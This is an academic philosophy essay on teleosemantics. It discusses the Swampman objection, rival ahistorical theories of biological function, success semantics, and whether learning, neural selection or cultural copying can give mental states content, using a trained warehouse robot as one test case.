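Many philosophers think that whether someone is conscious at a given moment depends only on the state of that person's body at that moment. If they are right, and Davidson was conscious when the lightning struck, then Swampman is conscious as soon as he appears. Suppose he has the experience Davidson would have had on seeing a ripe tomato. It presumably seems to him that there is something red in front of him. But if it seems that way to him, he is apparently in a state with content, and teleosemantics denies that he is.

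Teleosemanticists have answered in two ways. Dretske denied that consciousness depends only on the present state of the body, and concluded that Swampman isn't conscious. Neander and Papineau allow that he may be conscious but deny that his experiences are really about anything. The second answer fits Papineau's view that an experience's conscious character doesn't determine its content. But it implies that a sensation of red can occur in someone to whom nothing seems red in the ordinary sense, which many people find hard to understand.

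Dretske's answer has a different difficulty. Dretske and Michael Tye held that a conscious experience just is a certain kind of representation. Peters points out that if content also requires selection, the first animal with the inner state we call pain wasn't conscious of pain, but its offspring were, even though they behaved exactly as it did. Consciousness then seems to make no difference to what animals do, although we normally think we pull a hand away from a hot plate because it hurts.

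As Peters notes, the same reasoning applies to functions, but that is not much of a problem. A heart pumps because of its muscle, not its history, and nobody minds if having a function adds nothing to the force of the beat. The same conclusion about pain is harder to accept, so this seems a good objection to combining the two theories, though not to teleosemantics alone.

Tye once tried to avoid the result by allowing that creatures like Swampman can have content without a past. He proposed that if Swampman is getting on well in his surroundings, his states represent whatever they reliably correlate with there. Peters imagines an animal that runs away from a harmless slithery creature. Running wastes energy, so the animal's inner state doesn't help it get on well and, on Tye's proposal, has no content. Then the slithery creatures catch a disease that would kill the animal. Running away is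 now useful, so the state acquires content and may become conscious, although nothing in the animal has changed. Tye later gave up the view that Swampman is conscious.

### What H2O explains and history does not

These replies rely heavily on the comparison with water. In 2020 Peter Schulte argued that the comparison fails, even if every contentful state in the actual world has a history of selection.

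Water is H2O, and this explains the properties by which people first recognized it, such as how it flows and freezes. Water is also the liquid that covers 71 percent of the earth's surface, but that isn't what makes it water, because it doesn't explain those properties. According to Schulte, a history of selection doesn't explain the properties by which we recognize beliefs either. Papineau had assumed that we recognize beliefs by what causes them and what they make people do. These are facts about how a person works now, and the person's brain explains them. Since Swampman's states have the same causes and effects as Davidson's did, the explanation should be something the two have in common, and they don't have a history in common.

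Schulte thinks teleosemanticists can answer the objection by arguing that our ordinary idea of belief includes a standard that false beliefs fail to meet, and that a history of selection could explain this standard. Papineau doubts this. If the standard tells us what we really ought to believe, selection can't explain it, because no "ought" follows from a function. If it is a standard only in the sense in which some people think it incorrect to wear socks with sandals, theories that don't appeal to history can supply one too, because they also distinguish true beliefs from false ones. Teleosemanticists could reply that our ordinary idea of belief includes being *designed* to be true, but that is the claim their opponents deny.

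Papineau himself replied in 2022 that Schulte has misunderstood what the nature of a kind has to explain. It has to explain why the features typical of the kind occur together, not why each member has them. All samples of water have the same density and electrical conductivity, but neither property causes the other. When properties regularly occur together and don't cause one another, they presumably have a common cause. For water, this is its molecular structure, which Papineau therefore regards as its essence.

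The common cause needn't be inside the things concerned. Every copy of *Moby Dick* begins with the same words because all derive from one original, and tigers resemble one another because they descend from the same ancestors. Papineau's most important example is animals that catch insects in flight, such as swallows, bats and dragonflies. They tend to have sharp senses, large mouths or beaks and the ability to swoop. This combination evolved several times, not once in a common ancestor, because hunting flying insects requires it. How a particular bat grew may explain its wide mouth, but to explain why wide mouths and swooping go together across such different animals, we have to look at selection.

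Papineau argues that representation is such a kind, and lists five features that its instances usually share. The system has a producer of inner states and a consumer whose responses to them suit outside conditions. It normally has a range of these states for a range of conditions, such as a frog's different signals for insects in different directions. It can recognize the same thing in different ways, so a monkey can identify a leopard from the side or half hidden by leaves. It works in stages, for instance by detecting edges before shapes. Learning adjusts both what triggers the states and how the animal responds.

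Animals with one of these features generally have the others, even though representational systems have evolved independently many times. Sophisticated eyes alone have appeared in dozens of lineages. Papineau attributes this pattern to selection, which repeatedly favored animals that fitted their behavior to their circumstances. He concludes that a system represents if and only if natural selection has shaped it to help an animal do this. Selection explains why such different brains have so much in common, even if Schulte is right that brains explain behavior.

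### Swallows from the swamp and networks from the laboratory

Papineau's answer shows that the nature of a kind can lie in its history, but it is less clear that it does in this case. If a bird exactly like a swallow formed by accident in the swamp, flew off and lived on gnats, it would seem to be an animal that catches insects in flight, as surely as any swallow is. Papineau would have to say that it isn't one, because selection hasn't shaped it. It would be more natural to say that selection explains why there are so many such animals and why they are alike, but that an animal is one of them because of how it feeds.

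A critic can say the same about representation. Selection would then explain why so many systems have Papineau's five features, but the features themselves would make those systems representational. Papineau acknowledges that his rivals can treat history as a cause of representation rather than part of its nature. He replies that whatever explains why a kind's members share their features is the best candidate for what the kind is. That is plausible for water and tigers, but the swamp swallow suggests that it may not be for kinds we pick out by what their members do.

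The answer also depends on what the world happens to contain, as Papineau accepts in the case of swamp-creatures. If they were common, many systems would have the five features without any selection, so selection couldn't explain the pattern. This isn't a problem for his view at present, because no swamp-creatures are known to exist. Trained machines could be a problem, because they already exist in large numbers.

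Suppose engineers train a neural network to steer a robot through a warehouse. The network may well develop inner states that vary with the distance of obstacles, and other parts may use those states to turn the wheels. It might recognize a crate from many angles, detect edges on the way to detecting crates, and go on adjusting to rewards. It would then have all five of Papineau's features. But natural selection hasn't shaped it, at least not directly, to help any animal fit its behavior to its surroundings. So if we include the network among the examples, natural selection in animals no longer explains why the features go together in every example.

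Papineau could exclude the robot and treat it as the equivalent of XYZ. But he dismissed XYZ because it was imaginary, and he can't say that about robots. He could instead trace the robot's features back to its engineers, who evolved in the usual way and may have modeled the network on animal brains. That would explain the features they copied, but not the ones that appeared in training without anyone planning them.

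A better response would be to widen the essence. Perhaps the features go together wherever some process keeps what works and discards what doesn't, and natural selection is just the oldest such process. Papineau already accepts that learning, culture and changes within the brain can confer functions, so he has no strong reason to insist on animals or genes. The revised theory would still deny content to Swampman and to an accidental duplicate of the robot's network. But the required history would not have to be biological, and whether training counted would depend on how it works. Trained machines are therefore a bigger problem for Papineau's reference to natural selection than for his claim that content has a history.

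### Two laboratories

Richmond argued in 2025 that both sides have misused Swampman. Teleosemanticists may be right that we can't start by assuming that he has representations, since whether he belongs to that kind is in dispute. But he can still illustrate how scientific explanations work.

Richmond compares this with a student who hears that quantum mechanics refers to "observers" and concludes that it requires conscious minds. A teacher might ask the student to imagine a physics laboratory in a universe without consciousness. The equations would predict the results just as well, so the explanations don't depend on consciousness. It doesn't matter that such a universe is far-fetched. Similarly, researchers can use cardboard strips, which aren't worms, to learn which features of worms a toad responds to.

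Suppose that Davidson goes to one neuroscience laboratory and Swampman to another, and neither team knows which man it has. Each team studies how its subject remembers things and finds his way around, and explains what it observes by describing representations in his brain. Richmond expects the two teams to do equally well. If so, these explanations don't depend on a history of selection. And if we should define representation by its part in scientific explanation, as many teleosemanticists say, we shouldn't define it by history. The argument doesn't assume that Swampman represents anything, so it avoids Millikan's objection about kinds. Pointing out that Swampman will acquire a history once he starts learning doesn't answer the argument, because the team could study him before then.

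The fact that the teams can't tell the difference is weaker evidence than it looks, because two teams studying a genuine banknote and a perfect forgery would also get the same results, yet only one note would be money. But Richmond can reply that the teams would explain how the notes fold and burn without mentioning money, whereas explanations of memory do refer to representations. The challenge is therefore to name something that explanations in terms of representation are supposed to achieve and that the team with Swampman would not.

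History may matter in at least one way, by explaining why a creature's inner states fit the world. When Davidson walks home, his inner states fit the layout of the streets because he learned the route with a brain that evolved for learning such things. Swampman's states fit the streets equally well, but only by an enormous coincidence. A team studying him can use the fit to explain how he gets home, but can't explain why the fit exists. Richmond would say that this is a question about how Swampman came to have his abilities, which explanations of his behavior aren't meant to answer. A teleosemanticist has to insist that they are, and that a state which matches the world by pure luck doesn't yet represent it.

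## Functions without a history of selection

Teleosemantics could also answer the Swampman objection by keeping the link between content and function but dropping the requirement of a history of selection. Papineau thinks selection is part of the nature of representation, but he allows that analyzing representation in terms of functions that don't depend on the past can be productive. If Swampman's organs and brain states have functions as soon as he appears, he is not a counterexample to teleosemantics. But such a theory must still allow for things that fail to perform their functions, because teleosemantics uses these failures to explain error.

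### What would help

Nanay (2010), in *A Modal Theory of Function*, argues that the etiological theory is circular. The theory bases your heart's function on what earlier hearts did, so it needs a way to identify earlier hearts. If a heart is anything with the function of pumping blood, the definition of function presupposes functions. Shape can't identify hearts, because a malformed heart is still a heart. Common descent groups too much together, because an eagle's wings descend from the forelegs of an ancient amphibian, and nobody thinks the wings have the function of crawling. Excluding the amphibian as too remote doesn't help, because its eyes and the eagle's seem to be organs of the same type. The difference is that selection came to favor forelimbs for something new but kept favoring eyes for sight. Nanay concludes that drawing this distinction means classifying by function again.

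Neander and Alex Rosenberg replied that we can trace a line of descent and divide it wherever selection began to favor a different effect. Each stretch then has its own type and function. Nanay objects in *Function Attributions Depend on the Explanatory Context* (2012) that we can't trace the line from your heart to your mother's without already classifying both as hearts. This objection seems weak, because biologists can match an organ with its counterpart in a parent by comparing how the two develop, without first deciding what either is for.

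Nanay's own theory is worth considering even if the charge of circularity fails. It is called modal because it concerns what would happen rather than what has happened. Roughly, a trait has the function of doing F if doing F would contribute to the organism's inclusive fitness, which is its success in passing on its genes, including through relatives. Nanay makes "would" precise with possible worlds, which are ways things could have been. A world is closer the more it resembles the actual world. A trait has the function of doing F if there is a relatively close world where it does F and this contributes to inclusive fitness, and that world is closer than any where it does F without contributing.

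For example, Nanay's left foot could serve as a paddle for fast swimming, and in some possible world this makes Nanay a famous Olympic swimmer. But a world where Nanay paddles fast with no effect on fitness would be much more like the actual one, so paddling isn't a function of that foot. It may be a function of Michael Phelps's feet, because the theory applies to individual organs, not to types.

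On this theory, Swampman's heart has the function of pumping blood from his first moment on, because pumping would help to keep him alive. Nanay (2014), in *Teleosemantics without Etiology*, extends this to content by adapting Dretske's rule. In Nanay's version, a state represents something if carrying information about that thing would contribute to the organism's fitness. The rule covers only states that guide actions directly, such as the one that sets the direction of your reach and the width of your grip when you pick up a cup. So if Swampman reaches for a branch, one of his states represents where the branch is. But the theory doesn't cover his apparent beliefs about philosophy, because Nanay leaves beliefs and desires out.

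Fitness is an awkward standard even for reaching. Suppose someone throws you a live hand grenade and you catch it. Your state represented the grenade's position correctly, but the catch kills you. Nanay answers that the same information lets you duck in nearby worlds, but that the state is malfunctioning in the actual one. The second claim is hard to accept, because the mistake was your decision to catch the grenade, and the state was accurate and guided your hand to the right place.

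### The retina, the kiwi and the sparrow

A heart that skips a beat is malfunctioning on the modal theory, because it isn't pumping and pumping would help. But Artiga (2014), in *The Modal Theory of Function Is Not about Functions*, describes cases that the theory gets wrong. Suppose your retina and optic nerve are both damaged. In the closest world where the retina responds to light, the nerve is still damaged, so responding does you no good. On the modal theory, the retina therefore has no function and can't be malfunctioning. If a surgeon repaired only the nerve, the retina would gain a function and immediately be failing to perform it.

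Artiga also compares a kiwi with a sparrow that has a badly malformed wing. Neither can fly, and we can suppose that enabling either to fly would take about the same amount of change. The modal theory must then treat the two wings alike, although the kiwi's is vestigial and the sparrow's is defective. Nanay can't appeal to what other sparrows do, because the theory was meant to avoid relying on types.

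The modal theory also seems to attribute too many functions. Biologists disagree about whether the eyespots on butterflies' wings deceive predators, draw attacks away from vulnerable parts or attract mates. Since any of these would help a butterfly, the theory implies that the eyespots have all three functions and that there is nothing left to investigate.

Nanay's main defense is that functions depend on what we are trying to explain, because this determines which worlds count as relatively close. Suppose an organ could do something new and useful if its structure were different. If we want to know what the organ can do as it is, we ignore worlds where its structure differs, so the new effect isn't one of its functions. But the effect is a function if we want to know how a new environment might affect the organism's fitness, because we then include those worlds.

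Artiga asks whose explanatory interests count. If everyone's do, a heart may have no function relative to somebody's interests. If only scientists' do, the theory assumes what it was supposed to explain, because functions are the effects that scientists find especially interesting. A theory of content faces a further problem, because interests themselves have content. If what Swampman's state represents depends on what an observer wants to explain, the state doesn't have original content. This objection seems more serious than the theory's strange implications about retinas and wings, because it applies even where the theory's implications are plausible.

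### Contributing to an organism's goals

Corey Maley and Gualtiero Piccinini define functions by what traits regularly do. *The Ontology of Functional Mechanisms*, Piccinini's summary of their theory, defines a function as a stable causal contribution to the objective goals of organisms that belong to a biological population. *Rethinking Biological Functions*, by Dong and Piccinini, lists four biological goals: survival, development, reproduction and helping others. An organism needn't have these goals in mind, since they are what a population has to pursue to continue existing. The contribution has to be regular because some benefits are flukes. If a headache sends you to a pharmacy just before a bomb destroys your office, it doesn't follow that headaches have the function of saving people from bombs.

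Whether Swampman's heart has a function depends on which population he belongs to, if any. If the population includes everything built like a human, his heart immediately has the function of pumping, because such hearts regularly keep their owners alive. But if membership requires descent, he belongs to no population when he first appears, and he still has no ancestors an hour later. By then his heart has beaten about 4,000 times and kept him alive, but this gives it a function only if one creature can be a population.

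Dong and Piccinini (2024), in *Rethinking Functions*, hold that when a bacterium picks up a gene for antibiotic resistance from another bacterium, the resistance has a function immediately. This suggests that they would favor the first verdict, but it isn't decisive, because the bacterium belongs to a population and Swampman may not. Whatever we decide about his heart will also apply to his perceptions, because Piccinini bases the content of a sensory state on the information that the system producing it has the function of making it carry, provided that the state can guide behavior accordingly (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, entry on teleological theories).

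On this theory, a trait malfunctions when it doesn't make its contribution at the right rate in the right situation. Elselijn Kingma pointed out that a stomach full of food may stop digesting either because its owner is exercising hard or because poison has paralyzed it, but only the poisoned stomach is malfunctioning. In *Teleological Functions* (2021), Piccinini concedes that the original theory couldn't distinguish the two cases, and adds that organisms have limited resources. During exercise, the body diverts blood from the stomach to the muscles, which need it more urgently. No such need explains the poisoned stomach's failure.

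Fabian Hundertmark and colleagues raised a different problem. If a pneumonia pandemic prevented most lungs from supplying oxygen, lungs would no longer do so regularly and would seem to lose that function. Dong and Piccinini reply that we should consider only the occasions when a trait does contribute to the organism's goals. Suppose that 95 of 100 lungs have failed. The other five still help their owners survive by supplying oxygen, so that is the function of all 100. Similarly, hardly any sperm fertilize an egg, but those that contribute to reproduction do so by fertilizing one.

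This doesn't help if every token of a trait fails, as when a disease blinds an entire species. We could appeal to what the eyes would contribute if they worked, but Hundertmark objects that a womb would then have the function of releasing eggs, since that would be useful too. We could also count eyes that worked before the disease, and Maley and Piccinini do allow the relevant population to extend into the past, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry notes. This correctly implies that the blind eyes still have the function of seeing, but only by appealing to history. Garson argued in 2019 that the main theories usually called ahistorical all rely on history somewhere. Here it is a history of usefulness rather than selection, but Swampman lacks that too.

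### Parts that maintain each other

An organism stays alive by continually replacing and repairing its parts. The heart supplies the rest of the body with blood, and the rest of the body keeps the heart alive. Mossio, Saborido and Moreno (2009), in *An Organizational Account of Biological Functions*, call this mutual dependence closure. On their theory, a part's function is what it does to maintain a system that in turn maintains the part. The system must also be differentiated, meaning that it has distinct parts that help maintain it in different ways. A candle flame keeps itself going by melting the wax that feeds it, but it has no such parts, so nothing in it has a function.

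On this theory, Wright was partly right that a thing's own effects can explain why it is there. A heart's pumping can't explain how that heart came to exist, but it helps explain why the heart still exists, because heart muscle dies without blood. Mossio and colleagues can therefore explain why the heart is there by what it does, without mentioning any earlier hearts.

Swampman's first moment is a difficult case for accounts that base functions on a system's current organization. His organization is the same as Davidson's, so his heart should have a function immediately. But on these accounts a function must also help explain why the part that has it exists, and at the first moment the only explanation for Swampman's heart is the lightning. An hour later, his heart exists partly because it has been pumping, so it meets both requirements. Lalor (1998), in *Swampman, Etiology, and Content*,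 defends a similar view of Swampman's thoughts. They come to have content because something that confers functions explains why the structures underlying them are still there. On this view, content requires a history, but that history could be very short.

Malfunction is easy to explain when a part does its job badly. A weak heart that keeps someone alive is failing by the body's own standard, because it pumps less than the body needs. A blind eye is harder to explain because it does nothing to maintain the body, which survives without it, so it seems to have no function at all. Cummins's account had the same problem with a heart that can't pump.

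Dong and Piccinini discuss a proposal by Brandon Conley that might help. Conley holds that a part malfunctions when it fails to play the role that similar parts play in similar systems. If you have a blind eye, it is malfunctioning because other people's eyes guide them around. But this standard comes from other people's bodies rather than the organization of your own. We would also need a reason to compare a naked mole rat's eye with those of other naked mole rats rather than those of sighted rodents. The obvious reason is that naked mole rats share a recent ancestry, which is a historical fact.

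### A machine with no life to maintain

None of these theories requires selection, so one might expect them to apply to machines. The warehouse robot from earlier has an inner state that varies with the distance to obstacles. It doesn't reproduce, and we can suppose that mechanics do all its repairs.

Nanay's definition of biological function doesn't apply to the robot, because nothing the robot does could contribute to its inclusive fitness. Nanay sketches a separate definition for artifacts, on which an artifact's function is what would contribute to its user's goals. The Slinky began as a tension spring in a horsepower monitor for battleships, but its function now is to walk down stairs, because that is what people want it to do. The robot's state could have a function in the same way, but its content would then be derived, because it would depend on what the users want.

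Piccinini's theory covers artifacts from the start, and the chapter *Functional Mechanisms* allows functions to serve non-biological goals as well as biological ones, but the goals must be those of organisms. If the robot's state helps the owners run a warehouse, the state's function depends on their goals, and its content again seems to be derived.

A heart pacemaker detects the patient's heartbeat and regularly contributes to survival, which is a goal the patient has whether or not anyone thinks about it. On Piccinini's theory, a pacemaker's state might therefore have original content, but only because it is connected to a living body.

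Older goal-contribution theories attributed goals more widely, to any system that tends toward some state and returns to it after a disturbance. The robot could easily meet this condition. Mossio and colleagues report the objection that physical systems that merely settle into equilibrium meet it too. A marble in a bowl, for example, would have the goal of reaching the bottom. Counting only organisms' goals excludes the marble, but it also rules out the robot having goals of its own.

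On the organizational theory, the robot's parts have no functions, because the robot doesn't maintain them. Driving to a charger keeps the battery full, but it doesn't rebuild the motors. Mossio and colleagues expect their approach to eventually cover artifacts, but leave that for later work. A machine that continually repaired and replaced its own parts might qualify even if it never reproduced.

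So theories that give up history can tie functions more closely to living bodies. Selection requires that something persist or spread because of its effects, and Millikan applies this to words and customs, which aren't alive. The robot's training at least resembles selection, since it kept the settings that worked. But these three theories instead require fitness, biological goals or a body that keeps itself in repair, and the robot has none of these because it isn't alive.

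### Success without biological functions

Success semantics avoids this restriction because it explains truth in terms of the satisfaction of desires rather than biological functions. Papineau explains that, on this theory, a desire is for the outcome that it typically leads to and that makes it go away. Thirst leads people to drink, and drinking ends thirst, so thirst is a desire for drink.

Swampman therefore seems to have true and false beliefs from his first moment. When he is thirsty and bends down to a pool, the belief that guides him is true if the pool contains water and false if it doesn't, so the theory can explain error without a notion of malfunction. He has never drunk anything, so "typically" has to refer to what his thirst is disposed to bring about. An hour later, his beliefs still have the same content unless his dispositions have changed.

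Success semantics faces a difficulty because things other than satisfaction can make a desire go away. Suppose someone regularly deals with hunger by taking a pill that suppresses appetite. Hunger typically leads them to take the pill, and the pill ends the hunger, but hunger isn't a desire for pills. A teleosemanticist can say that selection favored hunger because it got food into the body. Success semantics has to exclude the pill in some other way.

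On this theory, the robot could have contentful states without being alive. Suppose a low battery puts it into a state that sends it toward the charger, and charging turns that state off. Another state makes it turn left at the end of an aisle. If the first state is a desire to be charged, the second may be a belief that the charger is on the left, and it is false if someone has moved the charger. But a toilet tank also has a state that lets water in until the tank is full, and nobody thinks the tank wants to be full. Success semantics explains what beliefs and desires are about once a system has them, so it needs a separate account of why the robot might have them and the toilet doesn't.

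## Learning, neural selection and cultural selection as sources of function

A driver can believe truly or falsely that a traffic light is red, but none of our ancestors had more children because they had true beliefs about traffic lights. If natural selection were the only source of functions, teleosemantics would have trouble explaining how anyone can think about traffic lights, microwave ovens or protons. Garson and Papineau call this the problem of novel contents. A similar problem arises for parts of the brain. Garson (2012) mentions in *Function, Selection, and Construction in the Brain* that one area of the visual system helps people to read, although writing is too recent for that area to have evolved for reading.

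Some teleosemanticists, including Neander, answer that natural selection explains only our simplest contents and something else explains the rest. Others look for processes that, like natural selection, keep what works, but operate within one lifetime or one society.

### The rat and the light

Dretske's answer relies on operant conditioning, a kind of learning in which an animal comes to repeat behavior that brought a reward. Stich gives the example of a rat in a Skinner box, where pressing a bar produces food when a light is on. Before training, a state in the rat's visual system already indicates that the light is on, but it does not affect whether the rat presses the bar. When the rat happens to press the bar with the light on, it gets food, and the state gradually comes to cause pressing. The state acquires this influence because it indicates that the light is on. According to Dretske,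 it therefore acquires the function of indicating this, and so it represents that the light is on.

This allows for error. If a reflection later sets off the state in the dark, the rat will press the bar without reward, and the state will have misrepresented the light. The rat's ancestors never encountered bars or lamps, so the function comes from the rat's own past.

The example has the same indeterminacy as the frog's signal. During training, the rat's state indicated that the light was on, but it also indicated that pressing the bar would bring food, because the experimenters had connected the two. Conditioning gave the state control over pressing as much because it indicated food as because it indicated the light. Dretske also requires the state to have guaranteed, during training, that the light was on, although animals can learn from signs that are only usually right.

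### Two synapses

Garson and Papineau give an example that doesn't require such a guarantee. They imagine a rat in a new environment where red things are edible and blue things are not. Red things tend to activate one neuron in the rat's brain, and blue things another. Both neurons connect to a third, which makes the rat eat whatever is in front of it. The connections are synapses, junctions where one neuron passes signals to the next.

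At first the rat tries to eat things of both colors. The "red" synapse is active just before the rat bites something red and gets food, and the "blue" synapse is active just before it bites something blue and gets nothing. Suppose the rat's brain therefore keeps the red synapse and eliminates the blue one. Garson and Papineau conclude that the red synapse now has the function of causing feeding, because it caused feeding in the past and that explains why it is still there.

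We can derive a content from this function using either of two theories discussed earlier. Feeding succeeds only if the thing in front of the rat is edible, so on Millikan's theory the synapse's activity means that there is something edible. On Neander's theory it means that there is something red, because the synapse responds to red things.

Garson and Papineau think the example works on either theory, but on Millikan's the content isn't really new. Rats have presumably always represented food, and all that has changed is that red things now trigger that state. The same difficulty arises if avoiding accidents strengthens a driver's tendency to brake at red traffic lights. Braking helps because other cars are about to cross, so Millikan's theory seems to imply that the driver's state means *cars are about to cross*. Neander's implies something like *red light ahead*. Neither is quite the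 thought that the traffic light is red. Conditioning seems to explain how we come to respond usefully to new things better than how we come to think about them.

Garson and Papineau admit that their example covers only simple perceptual states. For concepts, they suggest Millikan's later proposal that we keep a way of recognizing something if it doesn't lead us to contradict ourselves. They imagine someone who can't tell cotton candy from fiberglass insulation and has one concept for both. He tastes some of "that stuff" one day and finds it sweet, then tastes some another day and finds that it isn't. Because the two judgments conflict, he gives up the concept or splits it in two. If a concept survives many such tests, that is probably because it tracks a single kind of thing.

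This could explain how someone acquires a concept of traffic lights without evolution playing a role. But it works only if the learner makes the judgments that would conflict. Someone who never noticed a difference between traffic lights and railway signals could use one concept for both without ever contradicting themselves.

### Evidence from rats and kittens

The two-synapse example is imaginary, but Garson and Papineau cite research suggesting that brains learn in roughly this way. In 1954, Olds and Milner found that rats would vigorously stimulate certain regions of their own brains if they could. In 2011, Witten and colleagues showed that stimulating a group of dopamine-releasing neurons in the midbrain is enough to produce this effect. According to a widely accepted hypothesis, these neurons respond to *unexpected* rewards rather than to rewards as such.

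It is less clear how dopamine strengthens particular behaviors. One idea is that it reaches many synapses but strengthens only those that were active when it arrived. These would tend to be the synapses that had just helped produce the rewarded behavior. Garson and Papineau consider this idea plausible but not established.

There is better evidence that synapses compete. Garson describes a 1963 experiment in which Wiesel and Hubel deprived kittens of sight in one eye from birth. Neurons in a kitten's visual cortex normally respond to both eyes, but after a few months most of these kittens' neurons responded only to the eye that had stayed open, even when the other was uncovered. It seems that connections from the open eye drive out connections from the covered one, rather than the unused connections simply withering, because when kittens grow up with both eyes covered, their neurons can still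 respond to both.

Neither line of research shows everything the account requires. The kittens' synapses compete, but activity, rather than reward, determines which ones survive. The research on dopamine concerns reward, but how dopamine acts on particular synapses is still partly conjecture. Neuroscientists also disagree about how much of brain development involves such competition.

Some learning clearly doesn't involve selection. If a dog repeatedly hears a bell before it gets food, neurons that respond to the bell become connected to neurons that respond to food because they are active together. The connection forms whether or not it benefits the dog, so the dog's brain hasn't selected it for its effects.

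### Whether selection requires copying

Kingsbury (2008), in *Learning and Selection*, objects that keeping some things and losing others is only sorting. Selection also requires repeated copying, in which later items have certain features because those features helped earlier items produce copies. A surviving synapse doesn't meet this requirement because it produces no copies of itself.

Learned behavior may not involve copying either. When a pigeon learns to peck a button for food, each peck may come from the same inner state rather than from the previous peck, just as two red blood cells come from the same bone marrow without either being a copy of the other. But your mother's heart didn't directly produce yours, and we still count the two as members of one lineage. Kingsbury therefore allows that operant conditioning may well be selection.

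Kingsbury is more doubtful about human beliefs, because we acquire many of them by being told things. Someone who reads that Paris is the capital of France usually hasn't tried other beliefs on the subject and found that they work less well. Selection might still give us the concepts from which we make beliefs, but she argues that a thing doesn't get a function just from the functions of its parts. If a blade, a cog and a handle from other devices came together by accident and could open cans, each part would still have its function, but the whole would not be *for* opening cans.

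The point about being told things seems right, and it means that trial and error can't fully solve the problem of novel contents. The can opener is less of a problem. As Kingsbury notes, contents combine even if functions don't, so a belief could get its content from its concepts without having a function of its own.

Garson answers the main objection by arguing that functions don't require copying. According to his generalized selected-effects theory, a trait's function is whatever it did that caused it to reproduce more, or persist longer, than its rivals in a population. He argues that people accept the etiological theory because it explains why a trait is there and how it can fail to do what it is for. Both explanations work equally well for a synapse that the brain has kept. The synapse is there because of what it did, and damage could stop it from doing that again. So Garson thinks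 that anyone who accepts the etiological theory for these reasons has no good reason to insist on copying.

Roloff points out in *The Indispensability of Relational, Adapted, and Derived Proper Functions* that Millikan can often reach the same results by deriving a synapse's function from that of the learning mechanism that produced it. In ordinary cases it hardly matters who is right, because familiar learning mechanisms all evolved by natural selection. Garson and Papineau think addiction is an exception. Cocaine causes the brain to release dopamine without being useful to the animal, and so strengthens whatever behavior led to taking it. They say this behavior has the function of getting cocaine, although the learning mechanism evolved to find things like food. That is debatable, since one could also say the drug has made the learning mechanism malfunction.

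Swampman is a clearer test of whether learned functions must derive from evolved ones. His learning mechanism didn't evolve, so it has no function from which others could derive. If learned functions are always derived, he may never acquire any, but if persistence is enough to give something a function, he starts to acquire them as soon as a reward leads his brain to keep one synapse rather than another.

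### Hard rocks on a beach

Kingsbury's example makes persistence look like far too easy a condition for having a function. Waves wear away the soft rocks on a beach until only hard ones are left, so the remaining rocks have persisted because they are hard. Yet nobody thinks that a rock's hardness is for resisting waves, or that a rock that crumbles has malfunctioned.

Garson's reply depends on the words "in a population". He originally said that the members of a population must affect one another's chances of surviving or reproducing, which scattered rocks don't do. But Neander pointed out that rocks in a pile grind one another down, so Garson added that each member must affect many of the others. In a row of ten rocks, for example, only 9 of the 45 possible pairs touch. However, Roloff (2023), in *Populations of Neurons and Rocks?*, notes that in a pile of three rocks, each can affect both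 of the others. Brandon Conley suggested putting the rocks in a machine that shakes them until they have all collided with one another.

*Functions and Populations* (Garson 2024) therefore gives a new definition of a population. Its members must be of the same type, and they must affect one another's chances by using common resources in ways that help or hinder the others' use of them. Two hungry mice running for the same food pellet meet this condition, because whatever one eats, the other can't. A hard rock grinding down a soft one doesn't meet it, because the hard rock doesn't use up anything the soft one needed.

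The requirement may exclude too much. Richard Lewontin imagined two strains of bacteria in a test tube with more food than they can use. One divides faster and becomes more common, although neither affects the other. Suppose an enzyme causes the faster division. The table shows whether each trait would have a function under three possible requirements, assuming that the kitten's synapses compete for a limited resource.

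| Trait | Copying | Members affect one another | Members affect one another through common resources |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardness of scattered rocks | No | No | No |
| Hardness of rocks in a shaking machine | No | Yes | No |
| Signaling by the kitten's surviving synapses | No | Yes | Yes |
| The bacteria's enzyme | Yes | No | No |

None of the three requirements gives the natural result that the synapses and the enzyme have functions and the rocks don't. The enzyme also seems to be a counterexample to Garson's claim that his theory recognizes every function that the traditional one does.

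Bourrat (2021), in *Function, persistence, and selection*, objects that the population requirement is arbitrary, because biologists have no agreed definition of a population and some recognize selection without interaction. Garson answers that functions must not depend on anyone's interests, or they couldn't explain content. If a population were just the wolves in a certain region, somebody would have to choose the region, but whether two wolves affect each other's chances doesn't depend on anyone's choice. This is a good reason to define populations by interaction, but it doesn't show that functions require a population, since the fact that the enzyme made its strain more common doesn't depend on anyone's interests either.

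The requirement has an odd consequence for Garson and Papineau's rat too. The rat loses the blue synapse because blue things brought it no food. If it would have lost that synapse whether or not it kept the red one, then the two synapses weren't competing, and under the requirement the red one has no function and represents nothing. Yet reward connected red things with feeding in the same way whether or not the synapses competed. So the requirement doesn't seem principled, at least in a theory of content, and its main justification is that it excludes the rocks.

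*Generalized Selected Effects Functions, the Liberality Problem, and Interspecific Competition* criticizes the words "of the same type" for a similar reason. They are either arbitrary or allow organisms to acquire functions by competing with other species. The paper suggests that functions come only from "selection for service". If that means something persists because of what it does for something else, it better explains why the rocks' hardness has no function. The rat keeps a synapse because of what the synapse did for the rat, but a rock's hardness does nothing except preserve the rock. But the proposal might also exclude the mouse gene that gets into more than its share of sex cells, since that gene seems to serve only itself.

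Bourrat would accept that the hardness of rocks has a function, but a very weak and uninteresting one. A theory of content can accept this too, because rocks could have a function without representing anything, as hearts do. Nothing uses the hardness of rocks to guide behavior.

### How a phrase acquires a function

Words and customs fit the traditional theory better than synapses do, because people copy them. For Millikan, one thing is a copy of another if it has certain features *because* the other had them, and if changing those features in the original would have changed them correspondingly in the copy. Roloff's example is a photocopy, which reproduces the marks on a page but not the thickness of the paper. Your left arm isn't a copy of your parents' left arms, because you would still have been born with one if they had both lost theirs as children.

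Suppose a child learns to say "pass the salt" by hearing the family say it at dinner. This is copying, since the child would have learned different words if the family had used different ones. Earlier speakers who used the phrase often got salt, and got it more reliably than if they had used words nobody at the table understood. This is partly why people kept using the phrase and children kept learning it. If it had regularly failed to get them salt, speakers would presumably have stopped saying it. So its function is to get hearers to pass the salt. Saying it also makes a noise and may reveal the speaker's accent, but those effects don't explain why people still use it.

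The phrase "pass the salt" has this function even when it fails, for instance because the hearer doesn't know English. The content of a request, like that of a desire, determines when it is satisfied, and this request is satisfied if the hearer passes the salt. A guest might say the phrase sarcastically, to complain about the cooking. Millikan holds that it then has two conflicting functions, one from its history, which doesn't depend on what the guest wants, and one from the guest's purpose in saying it.

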